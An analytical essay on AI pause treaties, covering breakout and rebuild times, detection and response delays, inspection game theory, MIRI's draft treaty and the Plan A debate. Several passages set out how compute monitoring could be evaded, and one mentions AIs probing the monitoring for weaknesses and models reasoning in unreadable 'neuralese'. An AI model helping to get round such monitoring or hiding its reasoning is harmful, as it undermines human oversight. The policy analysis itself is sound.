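The target in each illustration below is a model as good as the best one on the day of the veto, running for a few hundred staff outside the veto holder's control. **Every duration is an assumption chosen to show the method.** Unless stated otherwise, each task could take half or twice the time given. The three parties without weights plan a final run of 10²⁷ operations on 500,000 H100-equivalents, which takes about two months at 40% utilisation. Nobody is trying to stop them, and they don't have to hide.

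In Illustration 1, a party has the weights and enough chips to run them. It needs a week to install the model and a week to test it, so R is two weeks, with a range of one to four.

In Illustration 2, the project has chips and staff but no weights. The staff kept their code and data. They need one month to get these working on the cluster, one for test runs, two for the final run and two for post-training. Each task must finish before the next can start, so R is six months. Meanwhile, some of the staff spend two months preparing exercises for post-training. Post-training doesn't start until the end of month four, so this work could take twice as long without delaying the model.

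The full range for illustration 2 is 3 to 12 months, but R is 3 months only if every task takes half the expected time. If each task's range covers 80% of the possibilities and the tasks are independent, the total has an 80% range of roughly 4.5 to 10 months. The tasks are unlikely to be independent, since a weak team will probably be slow at all of them, so the true range would be wider.

A fivefold difference in the number of chips changes R by less than three months. With 290,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling into China, the final run would take 100 days and the total would be a little over seven months. With 1.6 million, the high end, the final run would take 18 days and the total would be a little over four and a half months.

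In Illustration 3, a group has experienced staff and money, but no chips, weights or files. It expects to have a large cluster in eight months, though this could take as little as two if it can rent one, or as long as 18 if it has to build one. Meanwhile, the staff spend four months rewriting the code and collecting data, then three months running tests on a small rented cluster. They wait one more month for the large cluster, then spend a month adapting the code to it, two on the final run and two on post-training. R is therefore 13 months.

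If this party rented the large cluster in two months, it would save only one month overall, because the code and tests would still take seven months. A veto holder would gain a month by delaying the chips by a month, but would gain nothing by delaying only the tests by a month.

As a rough check, 13 months lies between the nine months Meta's new group took to get near the frontier and the 17 months xAI took.

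In Illustration 4, the project starts with only published papers and has to raise the money for everything else, which takes six months. Building a team takes 12 months, working out by experiment what the papers omit takes 15, the final training run takes three because an inexperienced team has more failures, and post-training takes four. These add up to an R of 40 months. A large cluster would be ready 12 months after the money arrived, which is 15 months before the team could start the final run.

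| Starting point | Tasks on the longest path | Fastest | Middle | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and chips | Installation, testing | 1 week | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Chips and staff | Restoring code, test runs, final run, post-training | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Staff and money | Getting chips, adapting code, final run, post-training | 6 months | 13 months | 28 months |
| Published papers | Raising money, building a team, experiments, final run, post-training | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months |

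In the fastest case for the party with staff and money, the chips arrive after two months, so the total rebuild time depends on how long the code and tests take rather than on chip delivery.

If others need seven months to detect and stop a rebuild, as in the earlier joint-project example, a veto would fail against the party with weights and probably against the one with chips and staff. It would usually bind the party with staff and money, but not if that party rented chips quickly and everything else went well.

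The 40-month estimate for the party with only papers holds only if no one else publishes a model that meets the target. Open-weight models have recently been three to six months behind the best closed ones. Unless the veto also stopped their developers, one of those developers would almost certainly publish such a model long before month 40, and the party could download it. The same could happen to the party with staff and money. An estimate of R for a weak party therefore depends on what everyone else is allowed to publish.

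### How long a follower needs to catch a frozen leader

The task network suits a party that knows how to build its target. But a follower trying to reach a frozen leader also relies on diffusion, and Gan has a formula for this case.

Let G be the gap in capability between the two. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. Once the leader stops, the gap changes at the rate

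dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when G(t) is zero, which means that e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Let u stand for δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

With u = 3.9 and δ = 0.13, this is 1.59 ÷ 0.13, or about 12 months.

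The raw lead in this example is only six months. Before the halt, the follower was keeping pace with the leader at a speed of a + δG₀, so the gap was worth G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀) months of progress. In terms of u, that is

raw lead = u ÷ (δ(1 + u)) = 3.9 ÷ (0.13 × 4.9) ≈ 6 months

Catching up takes twice as long as it would at the follower's original speed, because the follower slows as diffusion fades. At first, diffusion supplies 80% of its progress. After six months, the follower has closed about two thirds of the gap and is moving at less than half its original speed. By the end, it relies entirely on its own research and moves at a fifth of its original speed.

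Gan chose u to fit the 12-month figure and the six-month lead, so the formula doesn't confirm the 12 months. Both figures come from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). δ is then ln 4.9 divided by 12. Gan's fuller model, in which research accelerates, uses 0.106. Lifland and colleagues spent "the better part of a week" on their proposals and describe them as less "polished or thought-through" than the group's longer Plan A scenario.

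The catch-up time depends heavily on the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion, which is also an assumption. With a raw lead of six months, the formula gives a catch-up time of 8.3 months if diffusion supplies half of that progress and 15.4 months if it supplies 90%.

Gan may also underestimate the follower's research speed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, suggests that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The Chinese laboratory would then work at 53% of the American pace, four times the 13% in Gan's main calibration. In Gan's alternative calibrations, a follower at 42% of the leader's pace catches up in 7.6 months, and one at 71% catches up in six. Parrack's figures would therefore put catch-up time at around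 seven months, hardly more than the raw lead. These figures are also rough, but they show how much the 12-month estimate depends on a weak follower.

Catching up can take less time than the lead itself. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, even without diffusion. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so the follower has about twice as much as the leader had at the same stage.

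Gan's formula assumes that knowledge spreads gradually, but as Parrack points out, a rival that stole the weights or the secret methods could close much or all of the gap overnight. A follower with stolen weights and enough chips would be like the party in illustration 1, with an R of weeks.

### Aiming for two to three years

When estimates are this uncertain, negotiators can aim for a longer breakout time than they need. A September 2026 proposal for an AI pause, written ahead of a summit between President Trump and President Xi, takes this approach, using the idea of breakout time from the Iran deal. The agreement would stop development early enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. "Dangerous" here means AI that can improve itself without human help or help people carry out biological attacks.

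The target is this long because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment, and the aim is to be confident that the true breakout time is at least one year. The proposal argues that it is better to aim for three years and get one than to aim for one year and get four months.

In both examples, the estimate is three times too long. If errors that large are plausible, the lower end of the target doesn't provide the promised protection, because an estimated two years could turn out to be eight months. Suppose an estimate has an 80% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth, and is as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that the true figure is below one year is then 10% for an estimate of three years and 21% for an estimate of two. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an estimate of about four years.

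Even this may be too optimistic, because several kinds of surprise would shorten breakout time. Someone might publish a better training method, smugglers might have more chips than inspectors thought, or AI might speed up research more than expected. The last possibility makes it especially hard to choose where to pause. In Gan's scenario, a leader working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses all human scientists. The first half of that progress takes 15 months and the second half takes three. A pause at the halfway point would therefore leave a party with the leader's resources a breakout time of about three months, rather than the nine months expected at a steady pace. By Gan's equations, the pause would have to come only about a tenth of the way along to leave 12 months.

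It is doubtful that a pause at today's frontier would meet the target. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down, which was about 15 months away when he wrote in November 2026. AI that can improve itself without help would presumably come sooner. This forecast might be wrong, but if it is roughly right, a leading company that broke out with all its chips would need little more than a year. (A covert project with far fewer chips would take much longer.)

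The September proposal suggests addressing this difficulty by destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and the Mythos and Fable 5.1 models. That might add only a few months to the rebuild time because of the open-weight floor. Extending it from 15 months to three years would probably also require taking away a large share of the chips.

By contrast, limiting what companies do with their chips would do little to lengthen R, because a company that broke the rule could quickly move its chips back to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 on the share of compute that companies use to make their models more capable would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. In the paper's example of a company without a cap, the share is 64%. The estimated delay assumes that companies obey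 the cap.

The proposal would let the authority overseeing the pause correct mistakes along the way. If somebody leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority could order the deletion of the most capable permitted model. If an open-weight model exceeded the permitted level, the authority could reduce the number of chips that anyone may hold. These corrections would be useful, but they would come after the leak or release, so a party already planning to break out would have a head start. Members would also have to agree to destroy valuable property just when the danger of a breakout had increased.

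The one-year minimum is another weak point. The proposal describes the figure as somewhat arbitrary and justifies it by the slowness of human institutions, many of which hold their most important meetings once a year. A better minimum would be D + ℓ. If D + ℓ were four months, a two-year target would allow for an estimate three times too long. If it were 18 months, even a three-year target would be too short to allow for the same error.

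## Detecting a breakout and answering it in time

How much rebuild time is enough depends on the detection delay D plus the response delay ℓ, and nobody has measured either for an AI agreement. Detection starts with a sign such as an unexplained jump in a site's electricity use. Somebody then has to confirm that the site holds AI chips doing forbidden work, and attribute that work to a company, a government or a smuggling ring. The response delay covers the decision, the action, and the time before the action has any effect.

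The right response to a breakout depends on who is responsible. If a company is breaking the rules without its government's knowledge, a call to that government may settle the matter within hours, but if the government runs the project, the call only warns it that the project has been detected.

The stages can be very uneven, as they were with Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz. An exile group revealed the site in August 2002, and inspectors visited it in February 2003. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. Confirmation took six months and the decision nearly four years, though nobody doubted whose plant it was. (Iran did suspend enrichment for part of that time while it negotiated with European governments.)

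### Leaving openly and cheating in secret

If a state announces its withdrawal, the others don't have to detect it, so D is zero and they have the notice period to respond. In the earlier treaties that Finke surveys, notice periods range from three months (New START and the Biological Weapons Convention) to two years (the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922), with six months for the original START treaty and 12 for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Finke recommends four months for AI, which would be relatively short, since roughly seven in ten of the agreements in a data set of 86 require longer notice.

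Finke's short notice is meant to keep members ahead of an outsider, while MIRI's 12 months give time to disarm a member that leaves. During those months, Scher and colleagues would require the departing state to give up or disable its chip-making equipment and every chip cluster above the legal size, while the other members monitored it. They could still use force against it after it left. Scher and colleagues say they found no clear precedent for such exit terms.

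A notice period protects nobody if the departing state ignores it. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period. It tested a bomb in 2006. An agreement can also expire. Finke's would end after five years unless the members extended it, and developers who expected it to lapse could spend the last few months preparing.

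A state may also stay in an agreement and openly stop complying, as Iran did from 2019. For AI, this might mean expelling the inspectors from a declared data centre. The other parties would know the same day, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on ℓ. In a secret violation, D could easily be longer than ℓ.

### What inspectors would watch

MIRI's draft treaty would first give each state 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with its location and the type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of its chips. States would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any of these chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre and compare the register with chipmakers' sales records.

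Electricity use provides a separate check. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need at least 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the substations and transmission lines that supply so much power, and the heat the chips give off. Scher and colleagues add that governments would probably share electricity data more readily than other intelligence, because it is less sensitive.

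Inside a declared data centre, inspectors would mainly need to check what the chips are doing. Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would first have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training, and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Inspectors would use tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

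The draft also covers people. Scher and colleagues put the research staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred essential to frontier work. With so few, it would be practical to interview many of them and track where they work. Anyone who reported a violation would be protected from retaliation and offered asylum for themselves and their family. Whistleblowers may be the best hope of finding a project inside a military site, which foreign inspectors would struggle to enter. Whistleblowing could become less effective over time, though, because a project that uses AI for more of its research needs fewer people who might report it.

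Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, has a similar register and inspections but makes much more information public. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, describes the idea in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Data centres that do AI research would publish logs of their work as it happened, while those serving customers would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly government audits because a laboratory would know it had a month between audits. A small group of auditors might also mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research. A rival company's experts would be more likely to recognise it and would have a strong incentive to report it.

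### How long detection would take

The most specific published figures are in an appendix to MIRI's draft treaty, which sets target dates for registering clusters of each size. The table compares those dates with the time each cluster would need to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for registration |
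|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, the target date is about when the cluster could finish its first illegal run. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but nobody has tested whether inspectors could meet the dates. The dates are also hard to reconcile with the treaty's own text, which gives states 120 days to register everything. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies could find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and think locating the large ones would take days or weeks. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find.

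These estimates mostly concern ordinary owners whose government wants to find their chips, and they don't cover a government that is hiding its own. Scher and colleagues call this case a significant challenge but don't estimate how long such a project would go unnoticed, and public estimates in months are hard to find. The historical record isn't reassuring, since the Soviet centrifuge programme stayed secret for years.

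The AI Futures Project relies less on finding a hidden project quickly, because it expects such a project to have too few chips to threaten legal projects for at least a couple of years. If that is too optimistic and a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny share of the world's chips, Kokotajlo argues, the big companies could get there in months with theirs. That would make the current race even more dangerous than most people think, and a deal to restrain the companies more urgent.

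That argument works for superintelligence but much less well for nearer targets. A hidden cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about two months. If a veto is meant to stop a government from getting a particular kind of cyberattack model, a D of two years is far too long, no matter how slowly that government would approach superintelligence.

The draft treaty sets short deadlines for responding to a suspected violation. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then calls for a surprise inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, others may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The process can take about six days, plus the council's deliberations, for which the draft sets no deadline.

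Those deliberations could be the weak point. The council acts only by unanimity, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The accuser would then have to treat the refusal as evidence and decide alone what to do. The draft lets any member act on "credible evidence" without the council's permission, subject to its later review. But a government may hesitate to attack a data centre that no inspector has seen.

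### Restarting, sanctions and sabotage

In Gan's model of a pause, the leader responds to a breakout by restarting its own programme. If it has kept its chips, code and staff together, it could probably begin within days of deciding to. But restarting doesn't lengthen the violator's rebuild time, and may even shorten it by giving the violator someone to copy again. Restarting protects the leader's position, which may be all the leader wants. If the aim was to keep everyone from building a dangerous system, though, restarting is closer to abandoning the veto than enforcing it, since two countries are then building one.

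Sanctions are slower because governments have to agree on them and the loss then has to hurt the target. North Korea has tested five more bombs since the Security Council first imposed sanctions on it after its 2006 test. How much time sanctions add to an AI rebuild depends on whether the violator still needs to buy anything. Cutting off chip sales could delay a party with staff and money but no chips for as long as the embargo held, but it would do almost nothing to a party with half a million chips already running. An embargo would eventually wear down that stock too, since chips last only a few years, but a training run takes months and could finish before then.

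Sabotage could act faster. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the great powers were already in a condition they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with a cyberattack on a training run or, if that failed, by bombing the data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to start. They want governments to keep the threat credible without starting a war by making clear in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

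A cyberattack can take effect at once if the attacker already has a way in, but getting one may take years. The makers of Stuxnet, the program that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, reportedly worked on it for several years. The delay an attack causes may also be short. Ruining a two-month training run sets the violator back two months at most, and less if it has saved copies along the way. Destroying a whole data centre causes a longer delay, unless the violator is a large state that can move the work to another site.

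Both kinds of attack also require the attacker to know where the project is. MAIM is therefore more convincing against a huge, visible data centre than against a hidden one, since most of D + ℓ might pass before the attacker located the hidden one.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A tries to remove most of the response delay by preparing the attack before anyone cheats. It calls this mutually assured compute destruction, which Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), classes as a version of MAIM. The United States and China would each be able to disable the data centres the other had built since the deal. One method is to use new chips that stop working unless they regularly receive codes from the rival country. The other is to build the new American data centres somewhere like Mongolia and the Chinese ones somewhere like Canada, so that each country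 could seize the other's without attacking its homeland.

Withholding the codes might take effect within hours, and sending troops within days. In Kokotajlo's example, a country is a year away from superintelligence when it signs the deal in 2029, but by 2033 it has so many more chips that it might be only a month away. Destroying the new data centres would take it back towards a year. That would add at most 11 months of rebuild time, and probably less, because the methods developed since 2029 would survive.

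In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, 2026), Tom Davidson supports the basic logic of Plan A but gives three reasons to doubt that this part would work.

**Detection may come too late.** Davidson thinks that with all the chips built during the deal, an intelligence explosion that would once have taken a year might take a couple of weeks, or even a single day. If the other side needed several days to notice, the violator might already have finished. It might also have copied its new weights and methods elsewhere, giving it a head start on rebuilding after it lost its data centres.

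Kokotajlo relies on the public logs, which would let thousands of outsiders notice a violation at "approximately the maximum speed it could be noticed". That would help a great deal if the logs were accurate, but Davidson worries that a violator might have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring, and publicity doesn't solve that problem. He suggests that AIs everywhere should have safeguards against doing such work. His timetable is open to question, however. A commenter on his post points out that some experiments take a week however many chips there are, so a year of research may not fit into a day. If the explosion took two months instead, the six-day procedure in MIRI's draft would be fast enough, provided the council decided promptly.

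**Destruction may be too slow.** Davidson fears that a violator could fly in troops to defend its data centres, or that the chips' shutdown mechanism might fail when the rival needed it. He suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres. A third power would complicate this, because if China could reach some of Europe's data centres but the United States could not, the United States would have to trust China to disable them.

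The AI Futures Project recommends using the codes and the foreign sites together, so that each backs up the other. Kokotajlo also expects that staff about to lose a data centre would destroy the chips to keep them from the enemy. That seems plausible in an ordinary conflict, but a violator that needed only three more days to finish would have a strong reason to fight for those days instead of destroying the chips.

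**The injured state may prefer to race.** This objection worries Davidson most. In nuclear deterrence, expected retaliation deters a government from attacking, but under Plan A it could deter a government from enforcing the deal. If the United States cheated, China could disable the American data centres and lose its own to retaliation, or it could race and both countries would keep theirs.

China would also be in a worse position to win the race afterwards. In Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Each country also keeps a reserve that the other cannot destroy, about as large as its stock before the deal. The United States holds 80% of those reserves and China holds 8%. Destroying everything else would therefore increase the American advantage from less than two to one to ten to one.

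Destroying data centres would not be enough either, because by then chip factories and robots could quickly replace them. An attack would have to destroy the factories and robots too, which Davidson thinks would mean destroying most of the physical economy. A president might well want a few days to think before ordering that, which could be too long. As a possible remedy, Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision.

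Kokotajlo agrees the cost would be enormous, and says this is deliberate. If destroying a rival's data centres were cheap, governments might threaten it over a tariff. He thinks a state should be willing to do it only to prevent something worse, such as a rival's imminent total dominance, and should respond to lesser dangers with diplomatic pressure or trade restrictions.

Kokotajlo also concedes that the threat could fail. Suppose a new American president is keen on AI, and researchers have made real progress on safety. American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely, and other governments aren't convinced but think things will probably be fine. They might then be "too chicken to blow up the data centres", and the United States would go ahead. He still thinks this would be a great improvement on today's race, because the world would have had several more years to examine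 the evidence, and governments would have acted if they had expected to be conquered. He worries more that regulators might misjudge the danger and approve something they should have stopped.

This defence concedes that the threat does not bind anyone while the evidence is disputed, because governments will carry it out only when they are nearly certain of disaster. Evidence about a new kind of AI is likely to be disputed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique of the plan, objects that the plan has no real procedures for making decisions. Faster switches would shorten the action stage from weeks to hours, but governments would still have to agree on what would justify using them.

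Davidson proposes instead to stop building chips and data centres, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal then collapsed, a violator would have to build its extra data centres before it could use them. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative", but still prefers his own plan, partly because a government can destroy a data centre but can't make people forget an algorithm once it has been discovered.

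## Why the response window shrinks during a pause

If two rival countries obey a pause for two years but keep building data centres, either could break out faster at the end than on the day they signed, even with the same models. R has fallen without anyone cheating, while D and ℓ may be no shorter, so a veto that was binding at first may no longer be binding.

In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months whether or not there is a pause. Quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so a secret programme that starts a year later does its own research twice as fast. A follower that started one at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader, whose progress is frozen. After a year of compliance it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74.

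Catch-up time doesn't halve each year because the follower also relies on diffusion, which extra chips don't speed up. (Doubling the follower's own research in the simpler catch-up formula gives a similar figure for the first year, 8.2 months.)

Suppose inspectors take ten months to uncover a secret programme. They would find it in time if the follower started it on the first day of the pause, but if it started a year later, the follower would pass the leader before they found it. Comparing the two countries' best models would give no warning, because the gap between them would not have changed.

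### What the two countries would pay for inspections

Gan then asks whether two governments would agree to such a pause and how long they would keep paying to police it. At each review date, each government chooses to pause or secretly advance. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4. The countries split control equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

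| What happens | Payoff to the country | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 |
| It advances and its rival does not respond | 3.2 | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 |
| Both advance | 1.0 | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does (3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, 1.0 instead of 0.6 if it advances). Without inspections, both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

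Inspections can change this because a country that discovers a breakout in time would rather restart its own programme (a payoff of 1.0) than keep waiting (0.6). The cheating country then gets only 1.0 as well.

Let m be the average number of times a month that inspections would turn up proof of a secret programme, and w the response window in months. These findings arrive at random, so the chance that none arrives in time is e^(−mw). On average, then, a cheat gets

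1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw)

A country that complies gets 2.5. Cheating is no better than complying if e^(−mw) is at most 1.5 ÷ 2.2, which means

m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

The shorter the window, the more intensive the inspections have to be. Gan sets their cost to each country at 27 × m. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month, or about one every 18 months. The least that deters cheating equals the most they will pay when the window is

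0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. In the main example, restarting takes no time, so the window for responding to the follower is the follower's catch-up time. Gan fixes the window for responding to the leader at 12 months. Deterring the follower takes 0.0319 findings a month at the start, 0.0445 after a year and 0.0539 after 18 months. Catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the two countries will no longer pay for enough inspections.

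Inspections could still deter cheating at month 24, but only if they produced 0.0667 findings a month. Inspecting at that rate would leave each country with a payoff of 0.699, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. The agreement therefore fails even though nobody has cheated and neither country has gained on the other.

Even before month 18.9, nothing guarantees that the pause holds. If each government expects the other to race, both will.

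### Why a breakout would usually succeed

Inspections just strong enough to deter cheating would still give a breakout a 68% chance of succeeding. At the start of the pause, the average wait for a finding would be about 31 months, while the follower needs only 12 to catch up. With that average as D, the veto fails the test R > D + ℓ, so it doesn't bind. It still deters cheating in the game because a 32% chance of losing the prize is just enough to make cheating not worthwhile. A government that was more confident of hiding its programme might cheat anyway, and would probably succeed.

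The countries could gain only a little more certainty. Even if both did the most they were willing to from the first day, a breakout would still succeed about half the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate they would achieve with that effort.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The conclusion that the follower's catch-up time shrinks is much safer, because it holds in the model whenever the follower's research capacity keeps growing.

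How long cooperation lasts also depends heavily on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. The main example puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 40%, but Gan's own simulation of the race puts it at 80%. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart isn't credible, so no amount of inspection deters cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately. The agreement seems to work only if a race is dangerous enough that countries want to avoid it, but safe enough that they can credibly threaten to join it.

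Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If all that mattered were who first built AI that surpasses human scientists, the follower would have no reason to cheat, because it would still finish second.

### What moves the date

The table shows how the end date changes when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
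|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's early progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and needs no diffusion | Never possible |
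| The leader expects 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Both countries do equal safety research during the pause | 25.5 |

With half-price inspections, the game ends at month 31.8 because the follower then needs more time to catch up than remains in the planned 36-month pause. Equal safety research makes the pause less dangerous, which raises the payoff from pausing to 2.6. The countries will therefore pay more for inspections and have less to gain by cheating.

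The response window is shorter when rivals are more alike. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to make up a six-month lag, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main example. Halving the cost of inspections would let an agreement start, because the critical window would fall to 3.45 months.

Parrack's figures for American and Chinese laboratories imply a catch-up time of around seven months, which is only just above the critical window. With those figures, cooperation might end within weeks of the pause starting.

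If the two countries are equally capable, even a brief breakout puts the cheating country ahead, so whether cooperation lasts depends on how large a lead that country needs. Gan finds that cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a lead must be worth 12 months of full-speed progress to be decisive, but can't start if a six-month lead is enough.

The follower might also object to a pause that keeps it behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States may have to threaten China's trade to get an agreement. Gan's main example gives each country half of the control in both a pause and a race. If the follower expected only 40% in a pause but still half in a race, the same equations would give a critical window of about 15.6 months. The example starts with a 12-month window,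 so no agreement could begin.

### Dry tinder

Gan takes the growth of compute as given, but an agreement could limit it. In its early years, Plan A would instead let the stock of chips grow while pausing software progress from about 2030. Davidson, of Forethought, compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then using dry tinder to build the structures for managing it.

The calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own figures. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033, and each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Hence

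5 × 5 = 25 times as fast

This is why Davidson fears that a year-long explosion could take only two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033. By 2040 compute would have grown by another factor of 100, making the explosion roughly 600 times as fast as the year-long one. Under Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, 100 times as much compute would speed up research only tenfold, so a year-long explosion would take about five weeks. Most governments would still want far more time than that to make a decision about war.

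Banned algorithms add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies would have to publish new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms at once. More companies and countries would also acquire enough compute to attempt a breakout, and each would have reason to worry that another might go first.

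How bad this is depends on what would happen without Plan A. Davidson accepts that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A could make things much worse by removing the shortage.

Compute would grow more slowly later in Plan A, by a factor of about 1.3 to two each year from 2034 to 2040, compared with four in Gan's model. In the middle of that range, events in Gan's model would unfold about a third as fast, so cooperation could last for most of the planned five-year pause if nothing else changed. But Plan A would also share algorithms and narrow the American lead in compute. Both changes would make the rivals more alike, which shortens the time for a response.

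### Freezing chips or freezing software

Davidson's alternative would freeze hardware and let software improve slowly. The main objection is that algorithms, unlike compute, leak to secret projects. More hardware therefore shortens R mainly for countries that own large declared data centres, while better software can also shorten it for hidden projects. A hidden project would take much longer than a breakout in a declared data centre, which might be over within days, but it would be harder to see and might go unnoticed for years.

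Davidson also concedes that AI is probably safer if it improves through hardware. Developers with plenty of compute can use very large models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language, while those with less may need smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read. Davidson thinks developers will eventually have to learn to make neuralese models safe, and could use the more readable models to help.

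To reduce leaks, Davidson suggests better security and a preference for algorithms that work well only on very large clusters. Legal projects could also design their software and chips together, so stolen software would run badly on a hidden project's hardware. These measures are plausible, but nobody has shown that they would keep a determined government from benefiting from leaks.

Davidson is not sure which approach is safer, but favours freezing hardware first because that makes it easier to change course later. If better software turned out to be too dangerous, governments could allow more data centres. But if they had let hardware grow first and then found that they couldn't detect violations or destroy data centres quickly enough, they would have to demolish very valuable property, which few governments would want to do.

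But software progress is also hard to undo. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classes progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of chips as merely difficult to reverse. If governments switched to hardware after several years of better software, any hidden project would keep what it had learned. Davidson's argument from flexibility therefore depends on preventing leaks.

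Freezing both would avoid this choice, but would also delay the benefits of better AI. Barnett, who works at MIRI, describes a plan based on MIRI's draft treaty that would restrict research but still let monitored data centres receive new chips. Unless the plan also limited the number of new chips, the window for responding to a breakout at one of these data centres would keep shrinking.

### Losing the power to restrain AI before a pause begins

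Gan measures time from when two countries agree to pause. Barnett asks whether governments could still impose a pause if they waited, and lists 15 developments that might prevent it. Some involve chips that inspectors can't find or monitor, and others involve limits on training runs becoming ineffective. The rest are the arrival of dangerous models and political changes, such as a war between the United States and China or an economy that has come to depend on AI.

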